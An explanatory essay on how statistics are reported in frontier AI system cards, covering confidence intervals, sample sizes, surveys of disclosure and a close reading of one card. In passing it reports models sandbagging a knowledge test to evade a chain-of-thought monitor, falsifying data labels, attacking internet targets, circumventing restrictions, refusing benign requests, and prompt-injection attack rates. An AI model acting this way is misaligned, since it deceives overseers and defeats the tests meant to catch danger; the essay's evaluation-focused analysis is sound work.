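# Statistical reporting in frontier AI system cards

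## What a system card reports and the statistics needed to read it

A system card is a public report, usually released with an AI model, in which the developer describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces the genre to the model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to record what a model is for and how its makers tested it. A card for a leading model can now run past 200 pages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, treats "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as synonyms. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay from the AI Research Center, proposes reserving "system card" for a description of the whole product, but notes that developers use the label inconsistently.

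*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* examines system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere. Government AI safety institutes issue similar reports. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for its general models, an image generator and a cybersecurity model, with addenda for updates. Regulators, researchers, journalists, other developers and prospective users read these documents, but they usually can't repeat the tests, since a developer may have used a private version of the model or unpublished questions. Developers cite the results to support claims about how risky a model is, and regulators who must judge those claims often have little evidence besides the numbers in the card.

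### The main kinds of safety result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released under two sets of safeguards, has examples of all the main kinds.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into computers. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, on which human experts had averaged 0.221. Developers often run such tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has little or no training to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. This is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

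A second group of results covers how the model handles harmful requests and innocent ones. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests in seven languages. Anthropic also counts refusals of innocent requests. This count is necessary because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmlessness score.

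Attack success rates come from tests in which an adversary tries to make the model misbehave. In one test, an automated attacker hid instructions in material that Fable 5.1 read while writing code, and had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of its tries, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). Both figures are attack success rates, so a reader who sees only one needs to know whether it is per try or per scenario.

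Rates of misaligned behaviour measure how often a model lies, cheats or evades controls without being asked to. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and its evaluation traffic, and found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). The denominator is the number of completions in the monitored traffic, not the number of questions on a fixed list.

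Nearly all of these numbers are proportions or averages, calculated by dividing the number of times an outcome occurred by the number of times it could have occurred. The same few statistical tools therefore apply to most of a card.

### Why a model can answer the same question in two ways

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and in most uses draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token then joins the text from which the model computes its next set of scores. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the usual conversion is

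$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number the operator sets. Suppose that a borderline request leaves only two plausible first words, "Sure" and "Sorry", and that "Sure" scores one unit higher. At a temperature of 1 the model begins with "Sure" 73% of the time and with "Sorry" the other 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and as the temperature approaches zero the model picks "Sure" every time. Since everything after the first word builds on it, a single draw can decide whether a test records help or a refusal.

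Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but not all of the variation. The same calculation can give slightly different results depending on the chip and on how many requests the server processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences across several chips, models and batch sizes. They were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8, and at temperatures above zero they could change the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer outputs varied more between runs, which would explain why models that reason at length before answering are less consistent. Results for agents, which are models that use tools and take actions, can also vary because the outside world changes. Hydari and Iqbal point out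 that a web page can change even when the random seed is fixed.

According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, two tests of the same model can differ in score by more than the published scores of two rival models do.

So it matters what the model was tested on and how many times it tried. An *item* is one question, task or scenario in an evaluation. An *attempt* is one try at one item. A *run* is one pass through all the items. Anthropic's test of harmful coding requests had 61 prompts that the model should refuse and 61 that it should help with. The model received each prompt ten times, which makes 122 items, ten runs and 1,220 attempts.

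Developers' own vocabulary is less consistent. The same card uses "trials" for the 250 attempts in a test of browser exploits (50 items, five attempts each) and "rollouts" for attempts in a test of hidden instructions. In another hacking test, "410 runs" means 410 single attempts. A reader who mistook the 250 trials for 250 different items would think the test had five times as many items as it did.

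*Sampling settings* control how the model produces its output, such as temperature, reasoning effort, the token limit and the number of attempts allowed. They are easy to get wrong without noticing. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, discovered that some tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had let the model think, because a default had changed. With the setting corrected, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a computer-use test succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without thinking, about 20 times the 0.18% rate with thinking.

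### The standard error and the confidence interval

A test score is an estimate, and another set of similar questions would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited testing of the same kind would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives it for language models by assuming that the questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

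Take the simplest case, in which the model tries each of $n$ items once and every answer is right or wrong. If the true rate of success is $p$, the score on one item (1 or 0) has variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent scores has a variance $n$ times smaller, and the standard error is its square root:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows the true $p$, so the observed score takes its place. A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The average of many independent scores follows a bell curve closely enough that it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, which gives the interval

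$$p \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

Say a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} = 0.049$, or 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 9.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to about 70%. A second model that scored 55% or 65% on a test of this size might be no different from the first. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so halving its width takes four times as many questions. With 240 correct out of 400, the interval is about 55% to 65%.

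The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true rate or does not. If many laboratories each drew a fresh hundred items and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The figure after a plus-or-minus sign in a system card can be a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large. Readers can sometimes work out which it is from the other numbers reported. For example, Anthropic reports a harmless-response rate of 99.67% (± 0.66%) for Mythos 5.1 on 300 harmful prompts about elections. One failure in 300 gives a standard error of 0.33 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 0.65, so the printed figure is almost certainly the half-width of a 95% interval. The interval's upper end would be an impossible 100.33%, because the simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%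 and in small samples. The formula also requires $n$ to be the number of independent items, so ten attempts at one item can't be counted as ten items.

### What a reader may want to know from a score

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) proposes reading AI safety tests like laboratory experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A reader might ask at least three questions about a score in a system card.

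1. How did the model do on these items?
2. How would it do on other items of the same kind?
3. How would it behave in use?

The model got 60 of these 100 items right, and if the grading was sound, there is no sampling error in that statement. For some purposes this is enough. For example, one of Anthropic's biological tests covers ten named pathogens, and a reviewer who cares only about those ten doesn't need to generalize to others. A repeat of the test might still give a different result, because the model's answers vary from run to run.

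A confidence interval indicates how a model might score on other items of the same kind, so its meaning depends on what counts as the same kind. Miller assumes that items are drawn at random from a larger population, but few test designers literally do this. They write items or pick them for a purpose. Gray Swan built one benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks from 1,804 that people had submitted in public competitions, choosing attacks that worked against many different models. An interval around a model's score on that benchmark would apply, at best, to attacks selected in the same way, and not to a technique that someone invents next month. Some intervals are even narrower in scope. If a developer runs one fixed set of questions ten times and computes the interval from the ten totals, it shows only how much the score would vary on those same questions.

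A confidence interval on a test score does not cover uncertainty about how the model behaves in use. However many items a test has, it may be a poor proxy for the real situation. Batalis notes, for example, that a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has just failed. Testing the model on a million such protocols would shrink the standard error almost to zero but would not reduce this doubt.

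In one Anthropic test, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated campaign to suppress votes. Its median score was 29.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with the higher of its two risk tiers for manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, partly because the model was at the ceiling of the test and partly because Claude simulated the people the model was supposed to manipulate. Low rates of bad behaviour need the same careful interpretation. OpenAI added in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

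A reported result can reflect a different model from the one being tested. In the coding test where attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, safety classifiers had diverted 95% of the validly answered requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore a fair measure of the product as configured for that test, but not of the new model.

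The monitoring figure of under 0.01% is a closer measure of behaviour in use than any of these, because the monitored traffic included ordinary use as well as evaluations. But the users were Anthropic's own staff, and the figure counts only what an automated monitor detected.

### Five disclosures

*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* notes that a bare statement such as "82 percent accuracy" is incomplete and lists eleven missing details, from the dataset version to the date of testing. Five disclosures matter most for judging the statistical weight of a result, and the standard by McCaslin and colleagues has a place for each.

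- **The number of items.** This is the $n$ in the formula. With it and the score, a reader can compute a rough interval for a simple right-or-wrong test even if the developer gives none.
- **The number of runs.** Without it, 1,220 attempts could be 1,220 different prompts or 122 prompts tried ten times, and these are very different amounts of evidence.
- **The spread of results,** across runs or across items, as a standard deviation, a range or a full plot. Spread is not the same as the standard error: more testing shrinks the standard error, while the spread settles at whatever the model's real variability is. For dangerous capabilities McCaslin and colleagues want the maximum as well as the mean, because a single dangerous output may be enough to do harm.
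- **A confidence interval** or other measure of uncertainty, with its level (95% or otherwise). A reader also needs to know whether the developer computed it over items or over runs.
- **The sampling settings.** If a card omits the temperature or the reasoning effort, no calculation on the published score will recover them.

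## What surveys have found about how often the numbers are given

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of how often current system cards make all five disclosures. The closest surveys differ in what they cover. One covers three system cards and a single kind of risk, another a database built largely from leaderboards, another the academic papers that introduce new tests, and a few grade the thoroughness of reporting in general. Averaging their percentages would give a number with no clear meaning. A reviewer who reads that "most system cards omit confidence intervals" needs to know which cards the writer counted to judge the claim.

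### Three system cards compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports released with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. The models came out between April and June 2025, and each report covered chemical and biological risks. The comparison included only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. It left out red-teaming exercises and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, because STREAM doesn't yet cover them.

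The sample leaves out the developers with the weakest reporting. Reed and colleagues chose one report per company, and only from companies that had publicly committed to testing for these risks. Some other developers had released no report for their flagship model or had written too little about such tests to make a comparison worthwhile.

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum, which earns partial credit, and further elements needed for full credit. Two of the three authors independently graded most tests and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one author did the first grading of the Gemini report. They also sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. They acknowledge that the grades still involve judgment, and all three had helped McCaslin and colleagues write the standard. The standard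 came out after the developers' reports, so the developers could not have been trying to meet it.

The full STREAM checklist has 28 criteria, but at most 23 can apply to a single test because some are alternatives. For example, a test has either human graders or an automated one. Of these 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those 16 were each met fully by at least one. No report met the remaining seven even partly.

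The figure of 16 is more flattering than it looks. For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best grade that any report had earned on any test, so 16 is the score of an imaginary report that combines everyone's best habits. The real ones did worse:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, of those that applied |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on long-form questions about biological risk |
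| Claude 4 | at most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 5 of 19 on any test |

The two o3 figures are from the same document, so a card can describe one test well and another less well. These totals also measure more than statistical reporting. Most of the criteria concern other things, such as the threat a test is meant to detect or the graders' qualifications. Three of them bear directly on the five disclosures.

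Criterion 2.i covers the number of items. Reed and colleagues say developers could easily add this number by looking it up in a benchmark's original paper, which implies that some accounts lacked it. Readers can look it up too, if the benchmark is public and the developer used all of it. But the published number may not match the version the developer used. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used an early variant of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, with a slightly different question set from the final version.

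Readers depend on the developer for information about a private test. Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of "Bioweapons knowledge questions" and stated that it had 33 questions. Although Anthropic published none of the questions, readers can use that number to estimate the uncertainty in a score. A score of 50%, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 67%.

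Under criterion 4.ii, reports should give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. All three developers reported results on some version of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind, in its Gemini report, gave labelled confidence intervals. It left out human experts' scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic included. As a result, readers could not use any one of the reports to judge both how precise the score was and whether it was high.

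Reed and colleagues filled this gap by adding published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test is biased towards the model because the experts took a harder version.

Criterion 4.ii covers both uncertainty and runs, so grades on it don't show how often developers report each. A future survey would be more useful if it scored them separately.

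The clearest result is that none of the three reports met criterion 3.iii, which asks for a detailed account of elicitation, including how the developer sampled the model's answers and how much computing it allowed. Reed and colleagues say that many model reports give some basic information of this kind, but too little for a reader to tell whether a different set-up would have produced a higher score. They suggest that developers may withhold the details because attackers could use them or because they are commercially valuable. In that case, they propose that an independent third party could see the full account and vouch for it publicly.

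These findings are about a year and a half old and cover one area of risk. Reed and colleagues caution that three reports may not represent the industry, or even the three companies. Their impression was that reports had been getting more detailed.

### A tie that depended on the version of the test

The same comparison includes a case where the published scores did not show a difference between two models. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and an earlier model, o1, a score of 59% on the virology test, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

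OpenAI used a "single select" version of the test, in which the model picks the one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a considerably harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer in a list. When SecureBio tested o3 and o1 on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

According to Reed and colleagues, the easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. Confidence intervals around the two scores of 59% would not have shown this, because the two models may well have been equal on single-select questions. Readers needed a note that OpenAI had used the easier format and a sentence on how that might affect the result.

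OpenAI stated the format. It could hardly have discussed how it departed from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method only after the o3 report. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI explained very clearly how it had changed the test about laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

### Sampling settings in a large database

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which covers the sampling settings. It describes a system that gathers published AI test results into one database and flags what is missing from each. In June 2026 the database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Counting results for the same model, benchmark and scoring rule as one record gives 50,461 records.

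The temperature is missing from 93.9% of these records and the token limit from 95.6%. At least one of the fields that Reuel and colleagues consider the minimum for re-running a test is missing from 96.5%. For tests of agents, they also require a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, and no record has either. This is a low standard, since it does not include the random seed, the hardware or the number of runs.

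The database has results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic fields, while the outside parties' entries contained 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the reporting gap is worse when developers report on themselves.

When two organisations publish different scores for the same model, these missing settings are among the first things a reader would check. For example, three organisations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The database has 181 groups of results in which different organisations can be compared, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than five percentage points. That threshold is the same for every test and doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

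Some of the disagreements may also be matching errors. The same model or benchmark often appears under several names, and software has to work out which names belong together. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 by hand, the software was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. In one of their examples, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

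### Why a missing field may not be a missing disclosure

The records behind the 93.9% figure come from evaluation software, scraped leaderboards, and volunteers. Reuel and colleagues say the records are not a census of public reporting, so the figure does not measure the share of system cards that omit the temperature.

The database also seems to contain few of the safety tests that system cards are known for. Many of those are in-house tests that only the developer can run, so the developer would be the only source for their results. But developers are the only source for just 0.8% of safety benchmark entries, compared with 15.1% of entries for tests of agents.

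More importantly, a field that is empty in the database may be filled in the original document. This appears to affect another of the survey's headline figures, that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for. The database has a matching documentation record for 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks that organisations had used to test GPT-5, those with such a record scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median therefore appears to describe a benchmark whose documentation may be good but has not yet been added to the database.

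The same thing could happen to a temperature or a reasoning setting. A leaderboard typically shows the score, while the settings may be in a paragraph of a long PDF. For instance, in an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI states in prose that it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment and its capability tests at maximum effort. A program that copies scores from a table would miss that sentence.

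This may also account for part of the difference between developers and outsiders. Evaluation software can log the temperature automatically, so an outsider who submits the log discloses the setting without having to think about it. A developer's score is more likely to reach the database as a bare number from an announcement. The 0.0% is therefore good evidence that developers' scores circulate without their settings, but weaker evidence that developers never published the settings. A reviewer criticising a particular card has to check the card itself.

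### Statistical practice in benchmark papers

Many of the tests in system cards began as academic benchmarks, whose developers have been fairly lax about statistical reporting. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

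The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine specialists then read the remaining papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Second reviewers repeated the work for 46 papers. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate, averaging 0.52 across all the questions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16.0% could therefore be off by some points, but the true share is probably still below half.

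The count is generous in that a single significance test was enough for a paper to qualify. It also doesn't directly measure reporting in system cards. Bean and colleagues note that their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. They also studied the people who made each benchmark, not the developers who later ran it, and a developer can calculate a confidence interval even if the benchmark's creators never did.

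The review also found that few of the benchmarks meet Miller's assumption of random sampling, which matters when reading such an interval. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 17.1% sampled at least some of their items randomly, and 7.0% sampled all of them that way. About 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking questions that were easy to obtain, such as those from an existing exam.

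*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, repeats the 16% figure, citing Bean and colleagues. The figure still comes from a single count, so its repetition does not confirm it.

### Broader reviews of reporting

Before STREAM existed, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and by outside evaluators such as METR and the British government's AI safety institute. It scored each report on nine aspects of reporting, giving 0 points for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The overall average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30) and lowest on describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

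The aspect closest to statistics is "how", which covers the set-up of a test and the interpretation of its scores. Seventeen of the 20 reports got one point for it. The three that got two points were a report by the evaluator Apollo Research and the long technical papers on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5. Meta's much shorter model card for Llama 3 got only one point, so a reader who finds little about methods in a card may find more in the technical paper, if there is one.

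Staufer and colleagues did not score the number of items, the number of runs or confidence intervals separately, so a report could have earned its point for "how" without giving any of them. The study graded only how fully the reports described the work, not the quality of the work. It is mainly useful as a record of the period before anyone had proposed a detailed standard.

General measures of transparency show a similar pattern but are even less specific. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that companies tend to disclose the results of their capability and risk tests but disclose much less about their methods and whether others could reproduce the results. Companies scored 40 out of 100 on average, but the index also covers matters such as training data and usage, so this score does not measure the share of test results that come with adequate statistics.

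Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, draw on that index when they rate the reproducibility of safety evaluations as "low: summary statistic only". They argue that the most consequential claims often come with the least evidence that others can check. They may well be right, but this is a position paper, and the rating is a judgment about typical practice that isn't based on a count of reports.

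The most recent of these reviews, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), examines a single card in detail. Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. They saw similar practices at the other two companies, but credited Anthropic with giving more information than either about comparisons with rival models.

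Outsiders who can't obtain the configuration that a developer tested can't repeat the test, even if the developer describes it fully and publishes settings such as the temperature and token limit. They can still work out the statistical uncertainty of the original result if the card gives the number of items and runs.

Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented some of its safety results. In UK AI Security Institute tests included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. According to Simula, Anthropic reported this and other regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's summary gives the factor of seven but not the two rates or the number of trials. A rise from 1 failure in 1,000 trials to 7 in 1,000 has the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 70%. Only the first could be due to chance, so a reader needs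 the counts from the card.

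## What the system cards of 2026 disclose

None of those surveys records which of the five disclosures a 2026 card contains for each result. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a good candidate for this because it has all four main kinds of result, usually with figures for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes tests by outside organisations. OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026 and added appendices during the month.

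The table covers nine selected results from that card, so it can't show how common a practice is across the card or the industry. "No" means that the section's text and tables don't give the item, though a chart may still have error bars that the text doesn't mention.

| Result (section of the card) | Items | Runs or attempts | Spread | Interval | Sampling settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (10.1.1.1.1) | 322 questions | No | No | No | No |
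| ExploitBench, attacks on a browser component (10.1.2.1) | 41 flaws | 5 per flaw | No | No | Partly: tools, lowest effort |
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering (10.1.2.3) | 262 program files | 1 and 4 per file | No | No | Partly: tools, relative token use |
| Refusal of biology requests (10.2.2.1) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts (5.1.1, 11.3.1) | No | No | No | 95%, method not named | Partly: production safeguards off |
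| Hidden instructions, tested by Gray Swan (5.2) | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | No | No | Partly: safeguards on |
| Misaligned outcomes in office tasks (8.4) | No | No | No | No | Partly: with and without a confirmation policy |
| Simulated use by OpenAI staff (8.6) | 54,218 tasks | 1 per model | No | No | Partly: production software and prompt |
| Deliberate underperformance on a knowledge test (9.2.2.3.1) | 400 questions | 3 per question | No | 95%, Wilson | Partly: prompt conditions |

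### Counts for capability tests, intervals for safety tests

OpenAI gives an item count for nearly every dangerous-capability test it ran. The counts include 108 questions on laboratory protocols, 60 on tacit knowledge (the know-how that scientists rarely write down), 869 challenges in a hacking test called ExploitGym and 22 in another called Sandbox Bench. OpenAI often explains how the items are related, too. For example, SRE-Bench's 262 program files come from only 19 programs, compiled in different ways and with different protections. A model that can take apart one version of a program will probably manage the others, so a reader who saw only the number of files would overestimate the precision of the score.

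OpenAI doesn't report the sample size for most of its tests of how the model behaves. It says that the conversations in the main refusal test come from difficult cases in real use, but not how many there are. It also gives no sample size for the tests with users under 18 or the tests of whether the model respects a warning or an access restriction.

The simulation of staff use is an exception. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both models produce the next turn. An automated monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour. It flagged 34 of Astra's turns at the second-highest severity level, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none at the highest. OpenAI gives no interval around either rate, but readers can calculate one from these counts.

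The text gives no intervals for the biological and cyber capability tests that OpenAI ran, but it gives labelled 95% intervals for two safety tests, the jailbreak test and the test of deliberate underperformance. Capability results in this card are therefore better documented than safety results on counts, but worse on intervals. For a simple right-or-wrong test, a missing interval does little harm if the count is reported. Two results in the table have neither, which leaves a reader with no basis for estimating the uncertainty, and both concern the model's conduct.

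Results from outside testers tend to come with raw counts. In a simulated hacking exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Percentages alone (0.17% and 36%) would not have shown that the second sample is a hundredth the size of the first. Irregular, a security company, reported 86 of 226 challenges solved on one of its tests. SecureBio's results, however, appear mostly as percentages, such as 65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens. The card calls these scores "broadly comparable" without giving the number of questions.

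### What the brackets mean

OpenAI defines the bracketed ranges in its jailbreak table as 95% confidence intervals. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusal training, and the test uses a fixed set of them, all generated by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts (88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals don't come close to overlapping, so the gap is far too wide to be sampling noise. OpenAI notes that the gap may still exaggerate the improvement, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models.

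Neither the description of the test nor the appendix table gives the number of prompts in each category, but a reader can work it out for two of the five models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol's refusal rates are 85.8%, 81.3%, 89.5%, 90.5% and 79.8%, and Luna's are 73.8%, 73.0%, 77.0%, 89.3% and 87.5%. All ten are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, after rounding, as they would be if each category had 400 prompts. The intervals confirm this, because all ten match, to the last printed digit, a Wilson interval for 400 prompts with a continuity correction. A Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple formula near 0% and 100%, and the correction widens it slightly because successes come in whole numbers.

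Astra's intervals don't fit the method that fits Sol's and Luna's. For the most severe biology prompts, Astra's rate is 98.2% with an interval of 96.8% to 99.5%, but that method would give about 96.3% to 99.2%. OpenAI therefore seems to have calculated intervals in two ways within one table. The discrepancy is about half a percentage point, too small to affect any conclusion here, but readers wouldn't have to infer the method if OpenAI had stated it and the number of prompts.

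Brackets show intervals in the card's jailbreak table but have a different meaning elsewhere. In the table for HealthBench, a test of medical answers, Astra's entry is "64.7 (68.2, 3185)". The first number in brackets is the score before a penalty for long answers, and the second is the average length of an answer in characters. In the chart of Gray Swan's results on hidden instructions, shading separates the chance of a successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, rather than marking uncertainty as it does in many scientific charts.

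OpenAI also refers to statistical significance in several places without naming a test or a threshold. It describes Astra's results on harmful images as generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol's and adds that the regression on hate "is not statistically significant". The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna has similar remarks about extremism, sexual content involving minors, and self-harm. Most of these remarks excuse a worse score, and OpenAI usually counts better scores as improvements without mentioning a test. However, it calls an improvement on erotic images significant and says that none of the differences in one set of mental-health results were significant. Readers need the number of prompts to judge such remarks, because "not significant" can mean that two models perform almost identically on thousands of prompts or that the test had too few prompts to detect a serious decline.

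The card also uses "significantly" in its everyday sense, as in describing Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks". Readers can tell which sense applies only from context.

### The most fully reported result

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, without a monitor noticing. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could hide dangerous capabilities from the tests meant to detect them. The monitor was another AI model that saw only Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform under three conditions: with no mention of a monitor, with a statement that its reasoning was monitored, and with an explicit instruction to evade detection.

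The chart's caption gives the number of questions (400), the number of times the model answered each (three), and the level and method of the error bars (95% Wilson intervals). Another caption gives the same details for a parallel test on 50 programming tasks. If every caption in the card did this, most of the table above would be full.

Readers still cannot tell whether the formula treated the test as 400 questions or as 1,200 answers. Counting 1,200 answers would make the error bars too narrow.

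The main result is the monitor's recall, the share of sandbagged questions that it caught. A question counts as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly under normal conditions and incorrectly when told to underperform. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a net drop equivalent to about 64 of the 400 questions, so the denominator for recall may be closer to 64 than to 400. If recall were 10%, a Wilson interval would run from about 5% to 20% with 64 questions, or from about 7% to 15% if each question's three answers were counted separately.

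OpenAI's conclusion holds for any plausible choice of denominator. When told to evade detection, Astra brought the monitor's recall below 11%, while recall for GPT-5.6 Sol stayed near 100%. The choice would matter much more if the two models were ten points apart.

### A score with nothing around it

Compare the refusal test for biology, which bears directly on whether the model would help someone misuse pathogens. OpenAI reports three numbers per model:

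| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, share answered safely | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use, share answered safely | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign, share not refused | 0.989 | 0.978 |

The prompts came from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use. OpenAI doesn't report how many there were, what proportion came from each source, how many times the model answered each one, the reasoning effort, or an uncertainty interval. It summarises the results as a slight regression on benign requests and a substantially better safety bar.

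Readers can infer a minimum sample size from the digits in a reported score. If graders marked each response as safe or unsafe, a score of 0.998 requires at least 400 responses, because one failure among fewer would round to 0.997 or lower. The true number could be ten times higher. The 400 responses could also come from only 40 prompts, with ten responses each.

The score for benign biology requests fell by 0.011, a change OpenAI describes as "slight". Readers can't check that description because there is no useful lower bound on the number of prompts. With 300 prompts, the drop would mean about three extra refusals, which could easily be chance. With 3,000, it would mean about 33, which would be good evidence that the new model refuses more legitimate biology questions.

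Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a plus-or-minus figure for the corresponding kind of result, such as ± 0.73% on harmful requests without a system prompt, so nothing about this sort of test requires leaving the figure out.

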